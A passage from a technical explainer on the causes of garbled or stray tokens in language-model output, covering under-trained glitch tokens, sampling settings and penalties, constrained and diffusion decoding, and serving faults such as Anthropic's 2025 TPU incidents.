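The input vector, by contrast, changes only when the token occurs in the training text, apart from a routine shrinking of all weights that many developers apply. An unused token's input vector therefore keeps its random starting values or fades towards zero. When a user types the string, the model receives noise, or close to nothing, where a word should be. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, so the pushing on the output side also affects the input.

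### SolidGoldMagikarp

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes the best-known case, from January 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins asked older GPT models to repeat strange entries from their shared vocabulary, including the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had not been trained to follow instructions, three completed examples of copying and a fourth to fill in.

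| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | Ordinary English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

As the last column shows, random letters and digits caused hardly any trouble, because the tokenizer spells them from short pieces that the model knows well. The anomalous tokens failed because each reached the model as a single unit with no useful content, not because they look strange to people. Nobody has fully explained the differences between the three models. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-J has more under-trained tokens than GPT-2 and attributed this to its training data differing more from the tokenizer's, but GPT2-small did about as badly as GPT-J.

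Those particular strings are a problem in older models. Land and Bartolo reported that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidates they tried and that Claude 2.1 mishandled some, but that the Claude 3 family mishandled none. However, new vocabularies bring new entries of the same kind, and GPT-4o's included phrases that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

### Finding the neglected tokens

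Asking a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary is slow, so Land and Bartolo developed a three-step method that uses the model's weights to find tokens it probably never learned.

1. **Sort the vocabulary.** A program turns each entry into text and then back into tokens. It sets aside incomplete tokens, control tokens, and any entry that comes back as something else, since no ordinary text can produce that entry.
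2. **Rank the remainder.** If the model keeps separate input and output vectors, the program ranks tokens by the length of the input vector, and the shortest are the most suspect. If the two are the same, it takes the average output vector $u$ of some tokens that are certainly unused and computes each token's distance from it:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A small $d_i$ means training has pushed the token in the same direction as the unused ones. The bytes F5 to FF never occur in UTF-8 text, so their tokens are a convenient reference for unused tokens.

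3. **Test the top 2%.** The program gives the model very repetitive prompts in which any normal token would be highly likely to come next. It confirms a candidate if the token's probability stays below 1% in all of them.

Land and Bartolo could check the ranking properly on OLMo v1.7, because its training data are public. The ranking closely followed how often each token occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 met the 1% criterion. The 993 top-ranked candidates included 175 of these, so testing about 2% of the tokens was enough to find about 92% of the cases.

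In the models they examined, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues reported 12% to 20% in 2026, but with a much broader definition of a glitch token.

The ranking depends on how the developers initialised and shrank the vectors, which varies between models. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, tried to avoid this by watching the model's uncertainty instead. Their measure is entropy,

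$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the model spreads its bets. The four candidates for "The dog chased the" at temperature 1 come to about 0.96, and four equally likely ones would come to 1.39. When a model has to repeat a token it never learned, its guesses scatter over much of the vocabulary and the entropy is high.

GlitchMiner starts from one token, prompts the model to repeat it, and measures the entropy of the model's prediction. It then calculates how that entropy would change if the token's vector moved slightly, and uses the result to quickly estimate the entropy for the 32 nearest tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and repeats the procedure. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

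In the 2024 version of the GlitchMiner paper, a revised form of which appeared at AAAI 2026, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model in its first 2,000 checks, across ten models. Land and Bartolo's ranking found 886, and an earlier clustering method by Li and colleagues found 93. GlitchMiner's lead over the ranking varied by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking was ahead after 1,000 checks but behind after 2,000. On Qwen2.5, the two methods were tied after 1,000 checks and the ranking was slightly ahead after 2,000. The choice of method hardly matters for a single suspicious string, because the investigator can ask the model to repeat it.

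### Tokens that cause trouble when read, and tokens the model writes

All these searches look for tokens that disrupt a model when they appear in its input. A strange word in a model's answer is usually not a glitch token itself, although people often assume it is. Training pushes the logits of unused tokens so low that a model hardly ever writes one unprompted. In AI21's Jamba model, Land and Bartolo found a token that marks the start of a text. The model had clearly read it many times in training but never had to produce it, and even with prompts designed to elicit it, its probability was at most about one in a hundred million.

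The old GPT-3 experiments show that a defective token in the prompt can lead a model to write invented words made of normal tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins asked an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 to repeat 133 anomalous tokens, using twelve wordings and generating many thousands of answers. They estimate that about 15% of the answers contained "newcom". The GPT models could repeat "newcom" without difficulty when asked, so it is not a glitch token, though it looks like one. It is a normal fragment of "newcomer". Other fragments that kept appearing were "slaught", "senal" and "volunte", evidently from "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer".

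If removing or splitting a suspect string in the input improves the answer over many runs, an under-trained token in that string is probably the cause. If the input contains no such token, the vocabulary supplied only the pieces, and something else must have made the model combine them.

Unlike most bad tokens, incomplete tokens do appear in the output. Models that split Japanese or Korean characters routinely write incomplete tokens, which is why a single error can reach the reader as 保陼. Few studies have examined incomplete tokens in model output. Iwamoto and Kanayama did, but Jang, Wu and their colleagues tested only whether models can handle strings they are given.

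### The seahorse that isn't in the vocabulary

In 2025 users discovered that asking ChatGPT for a seahorse emoji could set off a long, rambling answer in which it repeatedly offered one animal, retracted it and offered another. Unicode has no seahorse emoji. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who says that somebody formally proposed one but the proposal failed in 2018. Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the belief that the emoji exists from the many people who share it, or may have generalised from other sea creatures that have an emoji.

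*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's account of the rambling, which the mistaken belief alone doesn't explain. To write a token, the model has to form a context vector $h$ close to that token's output vector. For a seahorse emoji, it forms something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", which would work for a fish or a horse. But there is no output vector at that point, and some token always gets the highest logit, so the program appends the nearest existing symbol, say a tropical fish. The fish is then part of the context, and the model continues with a correction, but the second attempt fails for the same reason.

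The way emoji are stored may add to the effect. The tropical fish, the horse's face and the dragon each take four bytes, of which the first three are the same (F0 9F 90) and only the last differs (A0, B4 and 89). A model that writes emoji in pieces can therefore produce three bytes that are correct for "some animal" and then have no correct last byte to add.

Futurism described the episode as an example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy could explain why a model agrees to the request, but not why it produces a string of fish and horses or repeatedly corrects itself. Huang's explanation predicts both. The quickest test is to ask for an emoji that exists, such as a dolphin. If the model produces it without difficulty, its tokens and sampling are working, and the only defect is that it treats a nonexistent emoji as part of the vocabulary.

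### Repairs

A user who has found a troublesome string can put a space in it or describe it in other words. A provider needs a fix that works for all users and leaves the text unchanged, such as splitting the text into different tokens. Zheng and colleagues show that instruction-trained models tolerate this better than one might expect. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance when they split the whole input at random and 90.8% when they split it into characters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept only 73.1% and 62.0%.

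Models can even do better on some tasks when the text is split into tokens differently from usual. Llama normally groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so a million becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

A crude way to fix glitch tokens is to delete the merge rules that create them, so that the tokenizer falls back on smaller pieces. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, they repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens, but 9.7% of the normal tokens stopped working, and the total number of bad tokens went up. The tokenizer often builds a good token from a bad one, as it builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so deleting the rule for the bad token removes both.

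GlitchPatch, which they published in October 2026, leaves the tokenizer as it is and swaps individual tokens after it has finished. The preparation takes place once, before the model goes into service. For each glitch token, a program lists the ways to spell the same bytes with normal tokens, picks the eight most promising by a rough score, and tries those out in full prompts. Each candidate has to pass three basic tests of repeating, spelling and counting. It then gets a score from twelve further prompts:

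$$U = \frac{\text{prompts repaired}}{12} - 2\,\frac{\text{prompts broken}}{\text{prompts passed before}} - 0.02\,\frac{\text{tokens added}}{8}$$

For example, a glitch token might pass three of the twelve prompts and fail nine. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes eight prompts and breaks none scores 0.667 − 0.005, or 0.662. If it also breaks one of the three prompts that the original token passed, its score drops by 0.667 to −0.005, and the program rejects it. The best candidate must pass four new prompts before it goes into the replacement table. During use, the system only looks up each token in that table and swaps it if a replacement is listed.

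GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens across ten models, with a range of 80.5% to 91.0%. The best rival method, which adds trained components to the model itself, repaired 70.7%. GlitchPatch damaged no normal tokens because it is designed not to touch them. On tasks closer to real use, such as copying a string exactly or completing a name in computer code, average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, which still left nearly a third of the answers wrong.

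Building the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and swapping tokens lengthened the requests that needed it by less than 1%. Each table works for only one exact version of one model, so the provider has to rebuild it after any further training. GlitchPatch also can't replace tokens that have no alternative spelling. In Qwen3.8, these make up 5% of the glitch tokens, and most are single bytes or very short units. Because GlitchPatch changes only the input, it doesn't fix altered characters that the model writes by itself.

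Those problems need a better vocabulary, which developers have to settle before training starts. Jang and colleagues recommend removing incomplete tokens from the finished vocabulary, or forbidding merges that cross a character boundary. Iwamoto and Kanayama want more whole characters in the vocabulary and would accept somewhat lower benchmark scores or fewer languages, since every entry for Japanese takes up room that another language could use. To prevent under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer on text that resembles the training data, prepare both identically, and check every entry by converting it to text and back. They also suggest looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, while the tokenizer is still easy to replace.

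## Checking the sampling settings: temperature, truncation and repetition penalties

The tokenizer can make an odd string possible, but it doesn't determine when it appears. The sampling settings, which control how each token is chosen, are the next thing to check because an investigator can often adjust them without changing the model.

### How often a rare token turns up

As in the earlier example, if each step has a 0.01% chance of producing an unsuitable token, about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one. The chance at each step depends heavily on the temperature, $T$. Dividing the logits by $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$. A token that is 10,000 times less likely than the best one at temperature 1 is about 520,000 times less likely at 0.7, but only about 460 times less likely at 1.5.

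The combined effect is larger still, because there are so many unlikely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 one good token has 99.99% of the probability, and 200,000 unsuitable tokens share the rest equally:

| Temperature | Combined share of the unsuitable tokens | 1,000-token answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.000001% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1.2 | 0.35% | 97% |
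| 1.5 | 11% | practically all |
| 2 | 82% | practically all |

Real distributions are less even, so these exact figures don't apply to a real model, but they show how text can look fine at one temperature and become garbled at a slightly higher one.

Two studies of simulated shoppers found by accident that output can break down at high temperatures. In pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), some answers at temperatures of about 1.6 and above began coherently, then drifted into unusual symbols and fragments of several languages, which suggests that sampling one bad token set off the rest. The problem occurred mostly with older models. Usually fewer than 5% of the OpenAI models' answers degenerated, but the share became unacceptable above 1.8. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which asked a question about nappies 1,000 times at each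 temperature, also reports nonsensical answers above 1.8.

### Removing unlikely tokens before the draw

Truncation is meant to prevent such draws. The three common rules can be compared on the earlier example, in which "The dog chased the" continues with "cat" (0.637), "ball" (0.202), "car" (0.142) or the fragment "ungsinstitu" (0.019).

- **Top-k** keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. With $k = 3$, the fragment goes.
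- **Top-p** keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, "cat" and "ball" reach only 0.839, so "car" stays too. That brings the total to 0.981, and the fragment goes.
- **Min-p** keeps every token that has at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.05, the bar is 0.05 × 0.637, or 0.032, and the fragment falls below it.

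The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The rules differ more when the model gives one word nearly all the probability. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". At temperature 1, "light" has 98.3% of the probability. At temperature 3, "light" has only 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. Top-p keeps adding words until they total 90% of the probability, so it includes "water" and many worse words. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 3.44% and keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

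The order in which the software applies temperature and truncation also matters. At temperature 2, "ungsinstitu" has a probability of 0.079 and the three real words together have 0.922, so top-p with $p = 0.95$ keeps the fragment if temperature is applied first. If the software truncates first, it removes the fragment before the higher temperature raises its probability. The investigator should therefore record the order along with the values.

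Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain mathematically why truncation works. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than $\delta$. Each token then gets at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that could really come next add up to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most

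$$1-e^{-\delta}$$

for all the tokens that could never come next, and a cut-off at that level removes every one of them. For $\delta = 0.05$ the cut-off is 4.9%. The price is that it also removes every legitimate word below 4.9%.

Some errors are unavoidable because the context vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In Qwen3.8-27B the vector has 5,120 numbers, according to its developer, Qwen, while the vocabulary has 248,320 entries. The model can't set that many scores independently, so some tokens get more probability than they should. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that when a bad token outranks a good one, no truncation cut-off can remove the bad token and keep the good one.

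### Stray English words are often not in the tail

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports a controlled test of temperature on Cohere's Command R model. The prompts were in six languages with non-Latin scripts, and the model had to answer in the language of the prompt. The scores below are the percentages of answers without stray English words.

| Temperature | Six-language average | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
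|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 86.5 | 95.9 | 74.5 | 74.7 |

The average failure rate rose from 2.8% at temperature 0 to 13.5% at temperature 1, so sampling accounts for roughly four fifths of the failures at the higher temperature. These answers were at most 100 tokens long, so longer ones would probably contain more stray words.

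Truncation made much less difference. At temperature 0.3, tightening top-p from 0.75 to 0.1 raised the average only from 96.3% to 97.4%. Command R's responses to 15 Chinese prompts suggest why. The model switched to English at nine points, where top-p had left an average of 3.56 candidates, against 1.61 elsewhere. In one case the English word "called" was the third most likely candidate, with a 22% chance after truncation. Nine switches are a small sample, but they seem to have happened where several words were likely and an English word was among them, rather than because sampling picked a very unlikely word.

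Beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once, avoided stray words better, with a best average of 99.0%. But when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, the share of answers with every line in the right language fell from 74.1% with one beam to 68.4% with ten.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as a way to keep text coherent at high temperatures. They gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, school mathematics problems that require written working. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

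| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions with four options each, the model scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p at temperature 3. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was no longer solving the problems. With min-p it could still name an option, which it rarely did with top-p.

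The min-p paper also reports a study in which people rated stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity. Fifty-four people gave valid responses, and the paper concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher". ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for a talk in 2025.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the data. The original analysis had left out a third of the ratings, those for sampling without truncation. It had also pooled all settings into a single test, including one with a top-p of 0.1, which produced very uniform stories. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the higher-diversity stories. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. In a second human study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p scored higher than the alternatives only in settings where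 it did worse than it had in others.

Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated the mathematics test with nine models, 31 temperatures and six values for each truncation rule. When every rule got the same amount of tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. However, they had used a prompt format meant for Llama models. In a rerun with the standard format, min-p had an advantage on 2 of 12 models.

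The two sides partly answered different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the best score each rule can reach at any temperature. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules at fixed temperatures, which they say is how people use them. They also cite independent replications of their benchmark results. An investigator of junk output at temperature 1.5 needs the fixed-temperature comparison, and the gap between 0.7% and 18.4% is far too large to be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but every rule does worse there. Lowering the temperature is therefore the better repair, and at 0.5 or below Nguyen and colleagues found little difference between min-p and top-p. Neither team counted invented words or changes of language.

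### Penalties can change which token comes first

Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so it never changes the ranking of the tokens. Penalties against repetition do. OpenAI's interface offers two, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula:

$$z_i' = z_i - c_i\,\alpha_{\text{freq}} - [c_i>0]\,\alpha_{\text{pres}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the token has already appeared. The frequency penalty $\alpha_{\text{freq}}$ is subtracted once for each appearance, while the presence penalty $\alpha_{\text{pres}}$ is subtracted only once, however often the token has appeared. OpenAI considers values of 0.1 to 1 reasonable and warns that raising them as far as 2 can noticeably reduce quality.

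Programs for running open models usually also offer a *repetition penalty* $\theta$. If a token has already been used, the penalty divides its logit by $\theta$ when the logit is positive and multiplies it by $\theta$ when the logit is negative. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found this rule in 15 such programs. Ollama, one of the 15, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default.

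Suppose an English answer has used "dog" eight times, "hound" three times and the German "Hund" not at all, and the logits for the next word are 14 for "dog", 12 for "hound" and 11 for "Hund". These numbers are invented, and the logit for "Hund" is unusually close to those for the English words.

| Setting | dog | hound | Hund | Chance of "Hund" at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 14 | 12 | 11 | 4% |
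| Presence penalty 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 11 | 16% |
| Frequency penalty 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 51% |
| Repetition penalty 1.3 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 11 | 51% |

In the last two rows "Hund" has the highest score, so greedy decoding would output it every time. Penalties apply to tokens, not words, so they can also cause misspellings. If the usual ending of a word has already appeared several times in other words, a different ending may score higher and produce a non-word.

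Hollows worked out when a repetition penalty changes the greedy choice. A used token with a positive logit $z$ loses to an unused runner-up that is $g$ behind if

$$g < z\left(1-\frac{1}{\theta}\right).$$

For "dog", the right-hand side is 3.2, and "Hund" is only 3 behind. This formula predicted the changed choices almost perfectly across 48,919 positions in code written by the open model StarCoder2.

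The damage from a repetition penalty is easiest to measure in text that requires repetition. JSON, a common format for structured data, uses the same brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. Hollows asked a small Qwen model for JSON that matched 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. A penalty of 1.1 reduced this to 95.5%, and a penalty of 1.3 reduced it to 23%.

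The same penalty can also have different effects on different models. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model's logits have no natural zero. The repetition penalty, however, treats positive and negative logits differently. If all three logits in the example were 20 lower, a penalty of 1.3 would turn the −6 for "dog" into −7.8, which is still above the −9 for "Hund". Hollows compared runs with all logits raised by 5 and lowered by 5. At a penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed, depending on the model, mostly because an early difference changed everything after it. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities removes the problem and restored the share of valid JSON to 97%, but it suppresses repetition less at the same setting.

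Qwen's model card for Qwen3-8B recommends a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce endless repetition, but warns that a higher value "may occasionally result in language mixing". The card for Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, repeats the warning but recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 when the model answers without reasoning first.

Neither card gives a rate or a reason, but the formula suggests a reason. As an English answer grows, most of the common English tokens have appeared at least once and are penalized, while nearly all Chinese tokens are not. A penalty of 1.5 multiplies the odds of an unused token against a used one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. That matters if the foreign word was already close in probability to the expected word, as English words were in the Command R test, but makes almost no difference if it was a million times less likely.

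A frequency penalty has no such ceiling. At 0.3, a full stop that has appeared 50 times loses 15 points, which divides its odds by more than three million. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) show a long reasoning text from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in which the penalty effectively banned common tokens one after another until the output broke down. Their alternative penalises repeated sequences within a fixed-length window, so ordinary punctuation stays available.

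### Forced formats, banned tokens and several tokens at once

Sampling software can also ban tokens. To force an answer into JSON or a programming language, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, then draws from the rest. This can produce text the model would otherwise almost never write. Suppose the model starts an answer with A half of the time, and after A it continues with a forbidden token 9,999 times in 10,000. The software can't go back and replace A, so it has to use the only permitted continuation, B. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the sequence AB then makes up half of all outputs, although the model gave it a probability of 0.00005.

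This happens because the ban checks only one token ahead. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that gives 17 permitted strings equal probability, so each should appear one time in 17, but banning tokens step by step changes those frequencies. For example, if one string started with 0 and the other sixteen with 1, and the model gave both digits equal chances, the string starting with 0 would appear half the time.

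Output constraints do more harm when their rules are incomplete. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), a small Gemma model wrote programs under a checker that accepted only part of TypeScript. The model gave these programs lower probability than the ones it wrote freely, and fewer of them worked. A required format can also force the model to split text into tokens in a way it normally wouldn't, which *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found can significantly lower accuracy.

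Banning all tokens of an unwanted language to prevent language switching can also make a model's answers less accurate. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models restricted to one language solved fewer problems on a mathematics test than models free to mix English and Chinese.

If the recorded log-probabilities come from the model's raw output, a token with a very low value at temperature zero points to a ban, a penalty or a fault, because greedy decoding alone would have chosen the most probable token.

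A different problem affects *diffusion language models*, which fill in several blank positions at the same time. In an example from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the prompt allows either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" and leaves two blanks. The model predicts each blank separately and multiplies the probabilities:

$$q(y_1,y_2 \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x)$$

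If "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" are equally likely, each word has a probability of one half in its position. Sampling the two positions independently gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, so half of the outputs will be "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter". Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because small errors can put "Harry" slightly ahead in the first blank and "Wars" slightly ahead in the second, making "Harry Wars" the most likely output.

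*Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (2026) calls such errors common and gives "Los Diego" as an example. The same thing can happen inside a word. According to *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tokens that make sense individually often fail to form a valid multi-token word when the model draws them in the same step. *ParallelBench* (2025) describes a minimum error that even an ideal model can't avoid when it fills all positions in one step, so better training can't fully solve the problem. The check is to make the model fill one position at a time and see whether the mixtures disappear.

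### The temperature-zero test

To find out whether sampling caused a glitch, the investigator runs the same prompts many times at the original settings and many times at temperature zero, then compares how often the glitch appears. Penalties, bans and forced formats should stay the same in both sets of runs, so that only the randomness changes. If the glitch still appears at temperature zero, another set of runs without the penalties, bans and forced formats shows whether they are responsible.

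Testing at temperature zero requires a few hundred different prompts of the kind that produced the glitch, because repeating one prompt adds little information. On a perfectly repeatable machine, every greedy run of the same prompt would give the same output. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes that commercial services vary a little even at temperature zero, but the runs will still be much alike. If 10% of answers are odd at the original settings, 300 prompts should give about 30 odd answers. If the same prompts give only two or three at temperature zero, most of the odd answers depended on sampling.

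| Result at temperature zero | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The glitch disappears | A token that always has the highest score | An unlikely draw, or a close competitor that sampling sometimes picks |
| It becomes rarer | Sampling as the only cause | A mixture, as with Command R |
| It is as common as before | Sampling noise | Learned preferences, the context, penalties or formats, or a serving fault |
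| It becomes more common | Sampling noise as the main cause | A preferred odd token that sampling often avoided, or a loop that greedy decoding encourages |

A glitch that persists under greedy decoding can't be sampling noise, because greedy decoding makes no random choice. Unless faulty software failed to pick the best token, the odd token had the highest score after all processing, as with the junk tokens that GPT-5.2 wrote at temperature zero. If the glitch remains with penalties and bans switched off, the investigator can next check the machine that computed the scores and the model's training.

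A glitch that disappears under greedy decoding is harder to interpret, because the greedy answer may have diverged early and never reached the sentence where the odd word appeared. With an open model, the investigator can avoid this problem by feeding in the saved tokens that came before the first odd one and checking the probabilities for the next token. If the odd token ranks first, greedy decoding would have picked it too. If it had a 22% chance, like "called", sampling picked it on that occasion, but the model had already given it a substantial probability.

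Greedy decoding can itself cause faults in reasoning models. The Qwen team tells users not to use it when Qwen3-8B is reasoning, since it can cause "endless repetitions", and Ginart and colleagues describe the same problem in other open reasoning models. A loop that appears only at temperature zero therefore comes from the test and doesn't help explain the original glitch. For these models, the single-step check on saved tokens is safer than generating a full answer with greedy decoding.

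## Checking the serving system: hardware and software faults

A glitch that persists at temperature zero with every penalty switched off may come from the serving system rather than from training. Even when the model's weights (the numbers set by training) are intact, the machines that run the model can compute token scores wrongly, lose a token while sorting the scores, or look up the wrong text for the chosen token.

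A model can produce worse output even if its file never changes, because the software that runs it can change. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen", he wrote, in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog. In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers changed the serving software twice within two days, and both changes caused faults.

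### Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's English answers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own interface. According to Anthropic's account of the incident, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), an optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, such as the Thai greeting "สวัสดี", and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

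A fault that changes a single logit can be enough to produce a stray fragment. In the earlier example, "The dog chased the", the fragment "ungsinstitu" had a logit of −1.0 and a probability of 1.9%. If a fault raised that logit to 4.0 and left the others alone, the probability would rise to 74%. Lowering the temperature would then make the fragment even more likely.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the problem from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 had it until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier notice that the problem with the two Opus models lasted 56.5 hours. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, were not affected. McAllister doesn't give the share of answers with stray characters or describe the configuration error further.

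### How the most likely token went missing

McAllister describes the second fault in much more detail. The software has to rank the tokens by probability before it can apply top-p. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips, and ranking them requires coordinating data between the chips.

Anthropic's models compute these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor is built for fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. XLA, the compiler that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, may therefore carry out some steps in fp32 to save time. Two steps that should use the same value for the highest probability can then use slightly different values.

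In a simplified version, "cat" is the most probable token, with a probability of 0.637, which bf16 rounds to 0.6367. If one step records the maximum as 0.637 and the next uses the rounded value and keeps only tokens that reach the maximum, the second step removes "cat" because of a difference of 0.0003.

Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code. They removed the workaround because they believed the rewrite had fixed the cause.

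The workaround had also been hiding a different error. The software picked out the most likely tokens with an *approximate top-k* operation, which saves time but is allowed to make mistakes among the least likely candidates. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token. The failures also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

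Losing the top token does the most harm when that token has nearly all the probability. Without "cat", the model would usually write "ball" or "car", and the chance of the fragment would rise only from 1.9% to 5.2%. But in the middle of a word, the correct next piece may have 99.99% of the probability, and losing it leaves only unsuitable tokens. Truncating afterwards doesn't help, because it keeps the most probable of those.

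Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. Complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so engineers reversed it there on 12 September. They couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change as a precaution. They then switched to an exact top-k operation and did more of the arithmetic in fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency. Meanwhile, they worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler.

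### Why the tests missed it, and what a character monitor can catch

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trials on small groups. McAllister writes that these checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final answer will pass a solution containing a stray Thai word if the answer is correct. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the failures.

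The complaints were confusing because, as Anthropic explained, each bug "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). A third bug, which sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Monitoring for unexpected characters takes little computation, because software can recognise a Thai character from its Unicode number. Suppose one in 100,000 answers to English prompts normally contains Thai for no good reason, or about ten in a million. A fault that affected one answer in 10,000 would add about a hundred more per million, which is easy to notice even though hardly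 any users would have seen one.

The monitor has to leave out translations and quotations. It also can't detect a wrong word in the right alphabet, so it would have caught the misconfiguration more easily than the top-k fault, which could replace one English word with another.

### ChatGPT in 2024 and Grok in 2026

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers, some with invented words. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* reproduces one that included "Would it glad your clicklies to grape-turn-tooth" and ended by repeating "Happy listening!" over and over. According to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*, Reddit users wondered whether OpenAI had changed the temperature. This was a reasonable guess because a high temperature can produce similar text.

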